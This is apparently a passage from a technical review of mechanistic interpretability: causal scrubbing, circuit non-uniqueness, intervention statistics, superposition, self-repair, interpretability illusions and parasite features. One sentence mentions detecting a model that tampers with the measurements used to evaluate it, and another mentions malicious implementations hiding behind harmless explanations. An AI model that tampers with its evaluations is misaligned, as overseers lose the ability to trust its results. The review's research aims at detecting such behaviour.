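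Unlike a typical interchange intervention, causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the changes that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct, so it also tests whether the hypothesis leaves anything out. Redwood Research used activations from real inputs to remove the information a part of the network carries without giving that part a value it would rarely or never have, which zero and mean ablation can do.

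Redwood tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% means that scrubbing leaves the network's error unchanged, and 0% means that it raises the error as much as shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs would. They started with a basic claim about which heads perform which checks, then added two claims about how the heads do it. Adding one of these gave a score of 88% or 84%, depending on which, and adding both gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

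They also tested a common explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. The simple version scored only 35%, but a version that allowed information to flow along several more paths scored 86%.

A few months later, one of the researchers wrote in a comment that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret such scores. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later said the results had persuaded the team to give up interpretability research. He thought one reason few people had adopted the method was that it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter disagreed about the method's influence and pointed to successful uses on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

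### False hypotheses that survive scrubbing

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits from left to right. They tested all 24 hypotheses about the order of the additions, and the hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher error. Every order gives the same total, so causal scrubbing can distinguish algorithms with identical outputs.

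It can do this only when the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps. Another of their programs took two digits from 1 to 9 and worked out whether 1/x0 < 1/x1. The hypothesis was that it checks whether x0 > x1. The program never compares x0 with x1 directly, but the hypothesis passed with no error because it treated the whole calculation as one step and the two comparisons agree for all the digits in the test. With negative numbers, they would sometimes disagree. For example, 1 is greater than −1, but 1/1 is not less than 1/(−1).

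The main weakness of causal scrubbing is that it compares average performance, so when its replacements help the network on some inputs and hurt it on others, the changes can cancel out. Suppose the right answer is x2, but a faulty network outputs x1. If the inputs are random 0s and 1s, the network is right half the time. To test the false hypothesis that the network outputs x3, causal scrubbing replaces its output on each input with its output on another input that has the same x3. This changes half the answers, but as many become right as become wrong. The network is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

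Redwood Research described a related problem in indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has negative name mover heads, which work against the heads that copy the right name. A hypothesis that omits the negative heads can look better than it should, which can hide that it also omits something helpful.

We could avoid much of this cancellation by comparing the original and scrubbed outputs on each input. But then an explanation would have to account for random noise in the network to score well, even if the noise doesn't help us predict how the network will behave elsewhere. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, researchers discussed choosing the permitted replacements that do the most damage instead of random ones. One of its authors thought this would catch their examples of cancellation but might be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

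Worst-case replacements still wouldn't help with the reciprocals, because none of the permitted replacements changes the answer. They also wouldn't help when two features always occur together in the data. If every prompt with a repeated name also has a comma, scrubbing can't distinguish a head that detects the repeated name from one that detects the comma.

### Scores for published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six published circuits. One of them, a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, passed the minimality test. For two of the six, they could remove 20% of the connections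 with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

In the same year, Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the method of ablation. Wang and colleagues, for example, used mean ablation to get a score of 87% for the indirect object identification circuit. If the reference prompts all have the same sentence structure, the average still carries information about that structure, and the circuit receives it even from the ablated heads. Zero ablation would remove this information, and resampling from a wider range of prompts would replace it with information about some other sentence. Each method can therefore give the same 26 heads a different score.

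The score also depends on whether we test heads or connections. Wang and colleagues kept or ablated whole heads, so a head in the circuit could still send information along all its connections, including any that their explanation left out.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined both problems in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model was given five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. It then had to copy the target word.

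They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurred in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they drew three separate samples of words and searched for a circuit using each, which gave 75 circuits. The search program, ACDC, starts with all of a model's connections and removes each one that can carry activations from a corrupted prompt without changing the output much.

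To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 80% | 76% |
| Pythia 160M | 59% | 56% |
| Pythia 410M | 45% | 43% |
| Pythia 1B | 48% | 47% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 39% | 37% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. But in the largest model, even two searches within the same band produced circuits with only 39% of their connections in common. A researcher who ran the search once for rare words and once for common words might therefore mistake this variation between searches for evidence that the model copies them in different ways. Comparison with a random baseline wouldn't have revealed the problem, because all 75 circuits beat 100 random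 circuits of the same size.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between bands mattered. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. The average gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the condition the added connections came from, whereas connections specialized for rare words should help mainly with rare words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that the model's internal representations were interchangeable between bands.

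The small remaining advantage for a circuit's own band was statistically significant under resample ablation but not under mean ablation, and it practically disappeared under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence on its own, because that method reduced the larger models to near-chance performance.

Testing at the level of parts instead of connections raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it restored connections that the search had removed. Two circuits with the same parts become identical under this test, even if they share no connections.

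A negative result like this could just mean that the tests can't detect specialization. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models, direct ablation showed that the two rules relied on different groups of parts, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The researchers again found different but interchangeable circuits on a second task, subject-verb agreement. They didn't test for specialization at particular word positions or in features within a part, so the models could still treat rare words differently at either level.

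### What a finite number of interventions can establish

The number of possible circuits is not the only source of uncertainty, because researchers can test each circuit on only a sample of prompts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. The answer depends on what they call the information distance, D. This is how much information an average intervention provides for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false, if we choose the interventions as well as possible. To be sure of eventually establishing a true claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false, we need on average at least

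log(1/α) / D

interventions, using the natural logarithm. If D is zero, no amount of data will help. For example, they built two networks, one with feedback between its units and one without, that respond identically to every input at a certain delay. Observing their outputs at that delay can't distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of about 20 to 1 after 17 trials.

Suppose we claim that some pair of attention heads carries the answer in more than 90% of cases. If the best pair succeeds in 94%, we need at least about 290 interventions for an α of 0.05. If it succeeds in 92%, we need at least about 1,260. Halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum number of interventions. He and colleagues' experiments took between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

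They applied this to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in random seed. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last word of the prompt with those from a run with a different right answer, then checked whether the model switched to that answer. With a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five models needed two, and in each of them only one pair was enough.

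Unlike the results from the XOR network, this result is unique, but it answers a much narrower question. The two or three heads carry the model's answer at the end of the prompt but need not be able to compute it, whereas Wang and colleagues' 26 heads were supposed to perform the whole task. The result also depends on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three, even though all five did the task almost perfectly.

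He and colleagues then tested claims about circuits in seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim in advance, along with a prediction of how many interventions it would require. They tested 223 claims that some set of at most a given number of heads was enough, and established 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of the claims.

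Showing that no smaller set would do took much more computation. A single example can show that a pair of heads is enough, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every one, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. Researchers who report a circuit without doing this have evidence that it works, but not that all of it is needed.

Researchers usually estimate a circuit's accuracy from a batch of prompts, which can be misleading when there are many candidates. To test this, He and colleagues chose a threshold half a percentage point above the best candidate's true accuracy, so any claim to exceed it was false. At least one candidate appeared to exceed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own method made no such errors in 3,600 tests, but it controls only sampling error. Establishing that two heads carry the answer doesn't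 tell us which algorithm produced it.

### Rivals and redescriptions

Some of the explanations in these counts may be the same explanation in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. This means that any network that fits one interpretation must also fit the other.

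The definition classifies the pair-matching examples correctly. Flipping the labels "same" and "different" doesn't change which networks implement the algorithm, so the relabeled version is a redescription. The crosswise method is a rival because our original network implements pair matching but not the crosswise method.

To allow for approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. For each network in either set, they find the distance to the nearest network in the other set. The largest of these distances is the distance between the interpretations.

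Equivalence then depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. If we treat Scheurer and colleagues' comparison of reciprocals as a single step, any program that gives the right answers for positive numbers implements both 1/x0 < 1/x1 and x0 > x1, so the two are equivalent. If computing the reciprocals counts as a separate step, a program that compares x0 and x1 directly implements only x0 > x1. Sun and Toneva accept this and argue that a definition of equivalence does not work without a fixed level of detail.

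The definition also depends on which alignment maps we allow. If we allowed every map, all correct algorithms for a task would be equivalent, because the theorem shows that any algorithm can fit a network. We therefore can't use the definition to decide which maps are legitimate.

Listing every implementation is impossible, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate test that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They make variants of a network by altering parts outside its circuit, since these changes shouldn't affect the algorithm. They then check whether the variants' activations resemble each other more than they resemble those of another network, allowing for linear transformations. The score, congruity, is close to 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the two networks and close to 0 if a network's variants are always more similar to each other than to the other network.

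They tried this on transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks.

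For indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. These scores would be expected if the families use different algorithms, and earlier studies had reported that their circuits differ. But the Pythia models share training data and a similar design, which might make their activations alike even if their algorithms were not. The test on lists is better evidence because the researchers knew the algorithms and varied the architectures.

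The method also relies on an existing circuit to determine which parts can be safely altered. If that circuit omits an important part, altering that part might change the algorithm. And even if two circuits implement equivalent algorithms, they can still support conflicting claims about which parts matter. This seems to be true of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits. They support the same account of how the model copies words, but a claim that a particular connection is necessary may hold in one circuit and fail in another.

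### When several explanations will do

Méloux and colleagues consider that we may not need a unique explanation. On a pragmatist view, which they associate with philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen, an explanation should serve a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling what a network does. If several explanations do this equally well, we can use any of them. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

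Shlegeris reached a similar position from his experience with causal scrubbing. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of large models. He recommends judging methods by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it.

This is a reasonable response to the 75 copying circuits. If we want to know whether a model copies rare words the same way it copies common ones, it doesn't matter much which of the circuits we use.

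Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, rival explanations of a network often aren't equivalent. They may agree on every test input but make different predictions about new ones, as the two comparisons do for negative numbers. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation gives no more assurance than the most malicious implementation that fits it. If a harmless algorithm and a harmful one both fit the evidence, we can't assume the model uses the harmless one just because it has predicted the model's behaviour so far. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which even the well-studied indirect object identification circuit failed systematically on certain benign inputs, despite its good average score.

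Rival circuits can also imply different ways to control a network. In the pair-matching network with a duplicate unit, the circuit with h1 and the circuit with d predict the same answers on all 16 inputs. Someone who trusted the circuit with h1 might try to disable the first comparison by setting h1 and h2 to zero, but d would still carry the comparison whenever x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. A pragmatist can reject the h1 explanation without asking which circuit is the true one, because relying on it fails to disable the comparison.

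The pragmatist therefore has to say which inputs and interventions an explanation should cover. The XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so rival explanations can differ little on new ones. Any of the 45,543 circuit-first explanations is good enough for predicting the network's answers. But if we also want to change a particular intermediate result, many of them may fail, and we have a practical reason to find out which.

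## Distributed representations and tests of single parts

The duplicate unit d was an exact copy of h1, so ablating both together was enough to show that the network needs one of them. Trained networks rarely contain such exact copies. They mostly use distributed representations, in which many neurons share one piece of information and each neuron helps represent several. We can therefore remove a relevant part and see no change.

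Suppose 100 units each have the value 1 whenever a prompt contains a name, and a later unit responds if their sum is above 50. Removing any one of the 100 lowers the sum to 99, so the later unit still responds. Removing all 100 would stop it from ever responding, so we can't conclude that a unit is irrelevant just because removing it alone doesn't change the response.

### Mixing the units of the pair-matching network

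We can give the pair-matching network a distributed code by mixing the four units of its first hidden layer:

h'1 = (h1 + h2 + h3 + h4)/2

h'2 = (h1 − h2 + h3 − h4)/2

h'3 = (h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)/2

h'4 = (h1 − h2 − h3 + h4)/2

In matrix notation, h' = Rh, where R is half the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Applying R twice restores the original numbers, so the next layer can undo the mixing by applying R again. The recoded network gives the same output as the original on every input.

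In terms of the distances a and b within the two pairs, h'1 is (a + b)/2 and h'3 is (a − b)/2, which are half of the units u and v that we unmixed earlier. The other two units carry information about which object in a pair has the larger code, which the later layers ignore. Both comparisons therefore depend on the same two units. Here is what happens when we patch into the run on (0, 0, 0, 0), where both pairs match:

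| Source | Pair that differs | Copy h'1 | Copy h'3 | Copy a = h'1 + h'3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | First | equal | unequal | unequal |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Second | equal | unequal | equal |

Copying h'3 flips the answer whichever pair differs, and copying h'1 never does. As with u and v, we have to copy a itself, which changes h'1 and h'3 by the same amount and leaves b alone. Over all 256 pairs of base and source, the claim that the copied part holds the first comparison does as follows:

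| What we copy | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| h'1 | 128 |
| h'3 | 128 |
| h'1 and h'3 | 128 |
| The direction h'1 + h'3 | 256 |

Adding h'2 or h'4 to a group of units makes no difference. No group does better than chance, although the network compares the first pair exactly as before.

Ablation is even more misleading here. Setting h'1 to zero or to its average, 0.5, leaves all 16 answers unchanged, so two standard tests suggest that h'1 is irrelevant. The answers don't change because h'3 is 0.5 or −0.5 when exactly one pair matches, and the network then outputs "unequal" for any h'1 between 0 and 0.5. Otherwise h'3 is zero and the output is "equal". But copying h'1 from (1, 0, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0) raises it to 1 and changes the answer to "equal". If we add a third kind of object with the code 2, zeroing h'1 makes 16 of the 81 answers wrong, because without h'1 the network cannot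 detect that both pairs differ when one has a distance of 1 and the other a distance of 2.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, compared directions with groups of neurons in the trained pair-matching network mentioned earlier. A search for directions in the first hidden layer reached an interchange intervention accuracy of up to 100%. A search through groups of neurons reached at most 60%, although the group closest to the directions they had found scored 73%.

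We can find the right directions and still be wrong about what they represent. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They found directions that seemed to store whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and patching them worked perfectly. But they could split these directions into parts that stored the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. The directions apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. A similar split of the first comparison in the pair-matching network reached only about 50% accuracy, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

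### More features than neurons

The recoded network has as many units as the original, so we can unmix its units exactly. A layer can also represent more features than it has neurons, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls superposition. Superposition could explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming terms. Training determines each feature's direction, which needn't line up with any one neuron.

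Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, each along its own direction at 120 degrees to the others:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction and adding up the products. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU unit turns the negative readings into zero, so the later layer reads A correctly. If A and B are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5. If all three are present, their directions add up to zero, so the activations are the same as when none of them is present.

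This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning each is present on few inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks trained on dense features represented only the most important ones. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports more superposition when inputs are sparser.

Now suppose we remove neuron 1 and count a feature as present when its reading is above 0.4. On inputs with only B or only C, the reading falls from 1 to 0.75, so the feature still counts as present. On inputs with A, the reading for A falls to 0, so A is missed. If A occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of not including it, and a researcher with that sample might never see a case in which neuron 1 matters. A larger sample would include A, but these rare errors would hardly change the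 average score.

Neuron 1 also shows why a list of single effects is not enough. It isn't needed to detect B or C alone, but when they occur together, they cancel out in neuron 2, and only neuron 1 still carries a signal.

Moving from neurons to directions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. A procedure that searches for a sparse set of features can succeed with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. So a layer could contain information that a sparse search can recover but no fixed direction reads reliably.

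### A task spread over several examples

Information can also be spread across positions in a text. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", and then a new input. The model was at least 96% accurate on each of the eight tasks.

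A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the last example. Cheng and Zhang then replaced that activation with its average from prompts for a different task, but this didn't make the model switch to the other task at any of the 28 layers. Adding noise at that position didn't reduce the model's accuracy either. By the usual reasoning, these results mean the position was irrelevant, even though the probe's accuracy there was perfect.

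The model did switch when they replaced activations at many positions at once. These are the results at layer 8, when they copied activations from prompts about capitalizing a word into prompts about repeating one:

| Positions replaced | Switched to capitalizing |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the examples | 96% |
| The outputs of all examples | 94% |
| The inputs of all examples | 0% |
| The last example only | 0% |

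We would expect this if every example's output carried information about the task, because replacing one output leaves four others that still indicate the original task. Noise at one position would have little effect for the same reason.

Cheng and Zhang conclude that no individual example position is necessary, but among the examples, they report noise results for only the last token of the last example. The 96% also comes from a single pair of tasks. When they replaced the example outputs for all 56 ordered pairs, the model switched only 16.7% of the time on average, and less than 10% of the time for 40 of the pairs. So for most pairs, replacing one position fails, and we don't know what would work. When they shuffled the positions for their best pair, the model still switched 55% of the time, so the information may not be tied closely to particular positions.

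Two of the other results are hard to interpret. The probe's perfect score may reflect the form of the text rather than a representation of the task, since a capitalized word or a digit is enough to identify the task. A probe on a random network might also do well. In the first half of the network, adding noise at the first token of the new input disrupted 53 to 100% of answers, and Cheng and Zhang infer that this position is necessary. But that token is part of the word the model has to transform, so the noise may have made the word unrecognizable.

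### Self-repair after ablation

The remaining copies of a piece of information can hide the effect of an ablation without changing, but later parts of the network may also respond to the ablation itself. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in language models and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns not to depend on any of them.

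*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to individual attention heads and to text from the full range of the models' training data. Self-repair still occurred, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied between heads. Ablating a head therefore underestimates its contribution, by an amount that may differ between heads.

Compensation can also occur without a backup taking over. Some late layers suppress the model's most likely answer. If we ablate a head that supports that answer, this suppression weakens too, so the answer loses less support than the head was providing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in its input.

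Suppose a head adds 1 to the score for "Mary". In one network, a later counterweight subtracts 0.4 times whatever the head adds. In another, a backup adds 0.4 only if the head adds less than 0.25.

| Head's contribution | Score with counterweight | Score with backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Removing the head lowers the score by 0.6 in both networks, so a researcher who knew that the head adds 1 would infer 0.4 of self-repair in each. Halving the head's contribution distinguishes the two networks, because it lowers the score by 0.3 with the counterweight and by 0.5 with the backup. The difference matters for disabling the behaviour, since removing the head is enough with the counterweight, but 40% of the score remains with the backup until we also find and remove the backup.

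Researchers have so far found compensating components only in late layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes this to measurements that become less reliable further from the output, so earlier layers may compensate too.

### Directions that create an effect

Because single units can be misleading, researchers often patch directions instead, as we did with h'1 + h'3. But patching a direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

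Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units, r1, r2 and r3, have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2·r2 + r3. The unit r1 varies with x but is disconnected, because it has no outgoing weight. The unit r2 is dormant, because it could change the output but is always zero. Only r3 carries x to the output.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, we calculate

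patched activation = base activation + (pS − pB)v

where pS and pB measure how far the source and base activations extend along v. The direction r1 + r2 corresponds to v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, the results are:

| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Copy r3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Copy the direction r1 + r2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network output the source's number, but the patch along r1 + r2 does not change r3. It gets the difference between the two inputs from r1's values and adds half of it to r2, where the weight of 2 restores the full difference.

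Makelov and colleagues believed they had found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Patching a single direction in one of the model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, seemed to change the model's information about the order of the names, even though earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and this direction passed further tests of its role in the circuit. They expect illusions to be common in MLP layers between components that pass information to each other, but they don't reject direction patching in general.

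Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". We can describe the copying network as computing x − x + x. The sum r1 + r2 equals x and the difference r2 − r1 equals −x, so the two cancel, and their total, 2·r2, contributes nothing. Changing only the sum or only the difference then reveals two pathways that already existed. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pathways that cancel perfectly.

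Wu and colleagues also object to the test for illusions, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether patching along the rest still has the effect. If we apply this test to r3, which everybody agrees is a sound direction, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so r3 counts as an illusion too.

The test does no better at detecting the disputed direction. Trimming r1 + r2 in the same way raises the output to 2.6, which is more than for r3. If we rescale the trimmed directions to a length of 1 before patching, both give the full 5. The network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it, and trimming turns r3 and r1 + r2 into that same direction.

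The evidence from GPT-2 small is also open to dispute. In the MLP layers, the patches made the model output the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, though the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied mainly on how far the patches moved the scores of the two names. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Their objection weakens the real-world example but not the mathematical one. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 published version of the illusion paper.

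We can still tell the two directions in the copying network apart by removing more than one direction at a time. If we set both r1 and r2 to zero, the output is still x for every input, whereas setting r3 to zero destroys it. We have to remove the whole plane of r1 and r2, because removing only the direction r1 + r2 turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1) and makes the output zero. This smaller removal pushes r2 away from its usual value, as the patch did, so the zero output doesn't prove that the direction is necessary.

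We can also change what the disconnected unit carries. Suppose r1 holds some unrelated number z. A patch along r1 + r2 now adds the difference in z to the output, so the network appears to use z. We could make it appear to use any other number in the same way. The explanation based on r1 + r2 is therefore vacuous in a way that the one based on r3 is not, even if cancelling pathways are real.

### Parasite features

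In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) develop this kind of replacement into a general result. They imagine a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights. Patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number can make the subject's gender control the verb. The model then seems to follow a rule that produces "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are".

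They call the patched direction a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, along which inputs differ in the property of interest, with a causally unrelated steering direction, along which a change alters the output. The discriminative direction can also affect the output. For example, the model might use gender to choose between "he" and "she". The illusions described by Makelov and colleagues are a special case of parasite features.

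Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two directions to match a network to the false rule if three conditions hold:

1. There is a steering direction, along which the output is of one kind above some threshold δsteer and of the other kind below −δsteer.
2. There is a discriminative direction, along which one class of inputs lies above some threshold δdisc and the other class below −δdisc.
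3. The two directions differ, and the classes are compact enough that

gap/spread > (max + δsteer)/(2δdisc)

Here, "gap" is the smallest distance between an activation and a steering threshold, "max" is the furthest that any activation extends along the steering direction, and "spread" is the greatest distance between two members of a class along the discriminative direction. The map takes the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a factor, and moves the base that far along the steering direction. The factor must be large enough to move the base across the threshold when source and base belong to different classes, but small enough not to do so when they belong to the same class.

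Suppose every activation is at 2 or −2 along the steering direction, both thresholds are 1, and the spread is 0.1. The gap is then 1. Two inputs from different classes are more than 2 apart, and the map must move the base by more than 3 to guarantee a crossing, so a factor of 1.5 is enough. Two inputs from the same class are at most 0.1 apart, so any factor below 10 keeps the base on its own side. Every factor between 1.5 and 10 therefore works, whether or not the model ever connects the two properties.

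Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also find parasite features, under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify differences, so it needs classes that are already far apart. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore excludes the d1/d2 match but doesn't exclude all parasite features.

They tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B. Their maps rotated the activations at the end of the subject and then applied a further linear transformation to just two coordinates. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 more. The maps made the subject's gender control the verb, and did so more consistently than rotations alone. The two other models they tried gave mixed results. The figures below are the best for any layer, and show how much a patch multiplied the odds of the verb form that the false rule requires:

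| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | About 13 times | About 12 times |
| Qwen2-1.5B | About 8 times | About 17 times |

In GPT-2 medium, the extra flexibility didn't help. The paper leaves open the possibility that plain rotations found parasite features in that model too.

No researcher would propose that English verbs agree with gender, so that example is harmless in itself. The other main experiment tests a plausible explanation, that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. If so, patching the stored value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but the more flexible maps found one that worked.

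Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. Success with 10 therefore gives no reason to think that the model uses the carry to change the tens digit, since the same method would also support the claim that the model uses it to add 7.

They also removed the two-dimensional plane that contained the supposed carry. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This is the same test used on the copying network, but here the small effect doesn't prove that the plane is irrelevant. Sutter and colleagues mention self-repair as a reason for caution. The result with other numbers is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the network responds to an ablation.

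Plotting the plane provides a further check. For the carry and the gender rule, ordinary inputs differed along one diagonal, and the output changed along the other. For real number agreement, inputs with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction h'1 + h'3 passes a similar check because ordinary inputs vary along it, the next layer uses all of it, and the variation and the effect concern the same comparison.

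Failing these checks counts against a particular direction, not against the variable itself. Llama may still store a carry in some other form.

### Can we single out one belief?

Philosophers debated what distributed networks mean for causal explanation well before researchers began patching language models. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a distributed network, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them don't exist. When we explain actions by beliefs, we assume that each belief is a separate state that can act as a cause on its own. For example, Alice might have two beliefs that each give her a reason to go to her office, but go because of only one of them.

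Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether sentences such as "dogs have fur" were true. The network's weights encoded all the sentences together, and the researchers could not find a unit or weight that stood for any single sentence. They trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, and found nothing common to both networks that they could identify with a particular belief. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one belief rather than another caused such a network's answer.

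They are right about the units of our recoded network. On (1, 0, 0, 0), h'1 and h'3 are both 0.5, and neither is the network's "belief" that the first pair differs. But we can still test whether that belief caused the answer by setting a = h'1 + h'3 to zero and leaving b unchanged. The answer then changes from "unequal" to "equal". So each belief can be a separate cause even if no single unit represents it.

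This reply was available at the time. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Paul Smolensky had proposed in 1986 that concepts in a network correspond to patterns across units, and that we might see these patterns only after changing the coordinates. Andy Clark answered Ramsey, Stich and Garon by pointing out that hidden activations group by meaning, and that beliefs could be causes at this higher level of description. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues discuss Nicholas Shea's similar suggestion that a representation could be a set of points in the space of possible activations of a group of units. On any of these views, two networks with no weights in common could still share a belief.

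The reply works better for a thought than for a memory. Direction a has a value only while the network processes an input, whereas people still believe that dogs have fur when they are thinking about something else. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already objected for this reason to identifying beliefs with passing patterns of activation. To answer them fully, we would need to find separate beliefs in the weights.

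A small change to one weight matrix can make a language model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which seems to offer such evidence. But Makelov and colleagues show that this kind of edit can have roughly the same effect as a patch along a single direction, including by activating a dormant pathway. This could explain why edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. They also cite findings that edits often fail to change logically related facts. If an edit changed a belief in the ordinary sense, we would expect many of the belief's consequences to change too.

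We could instead identify a belief with a group of parts, like the example outputs that together carried the task in Llama. However, we can always make the group large enough to control the answer. For example, copying both h'1 and h'3 gives us full control but changes both comparisons. A group singles out a belief only if we can use it to change that belief without changing the others.

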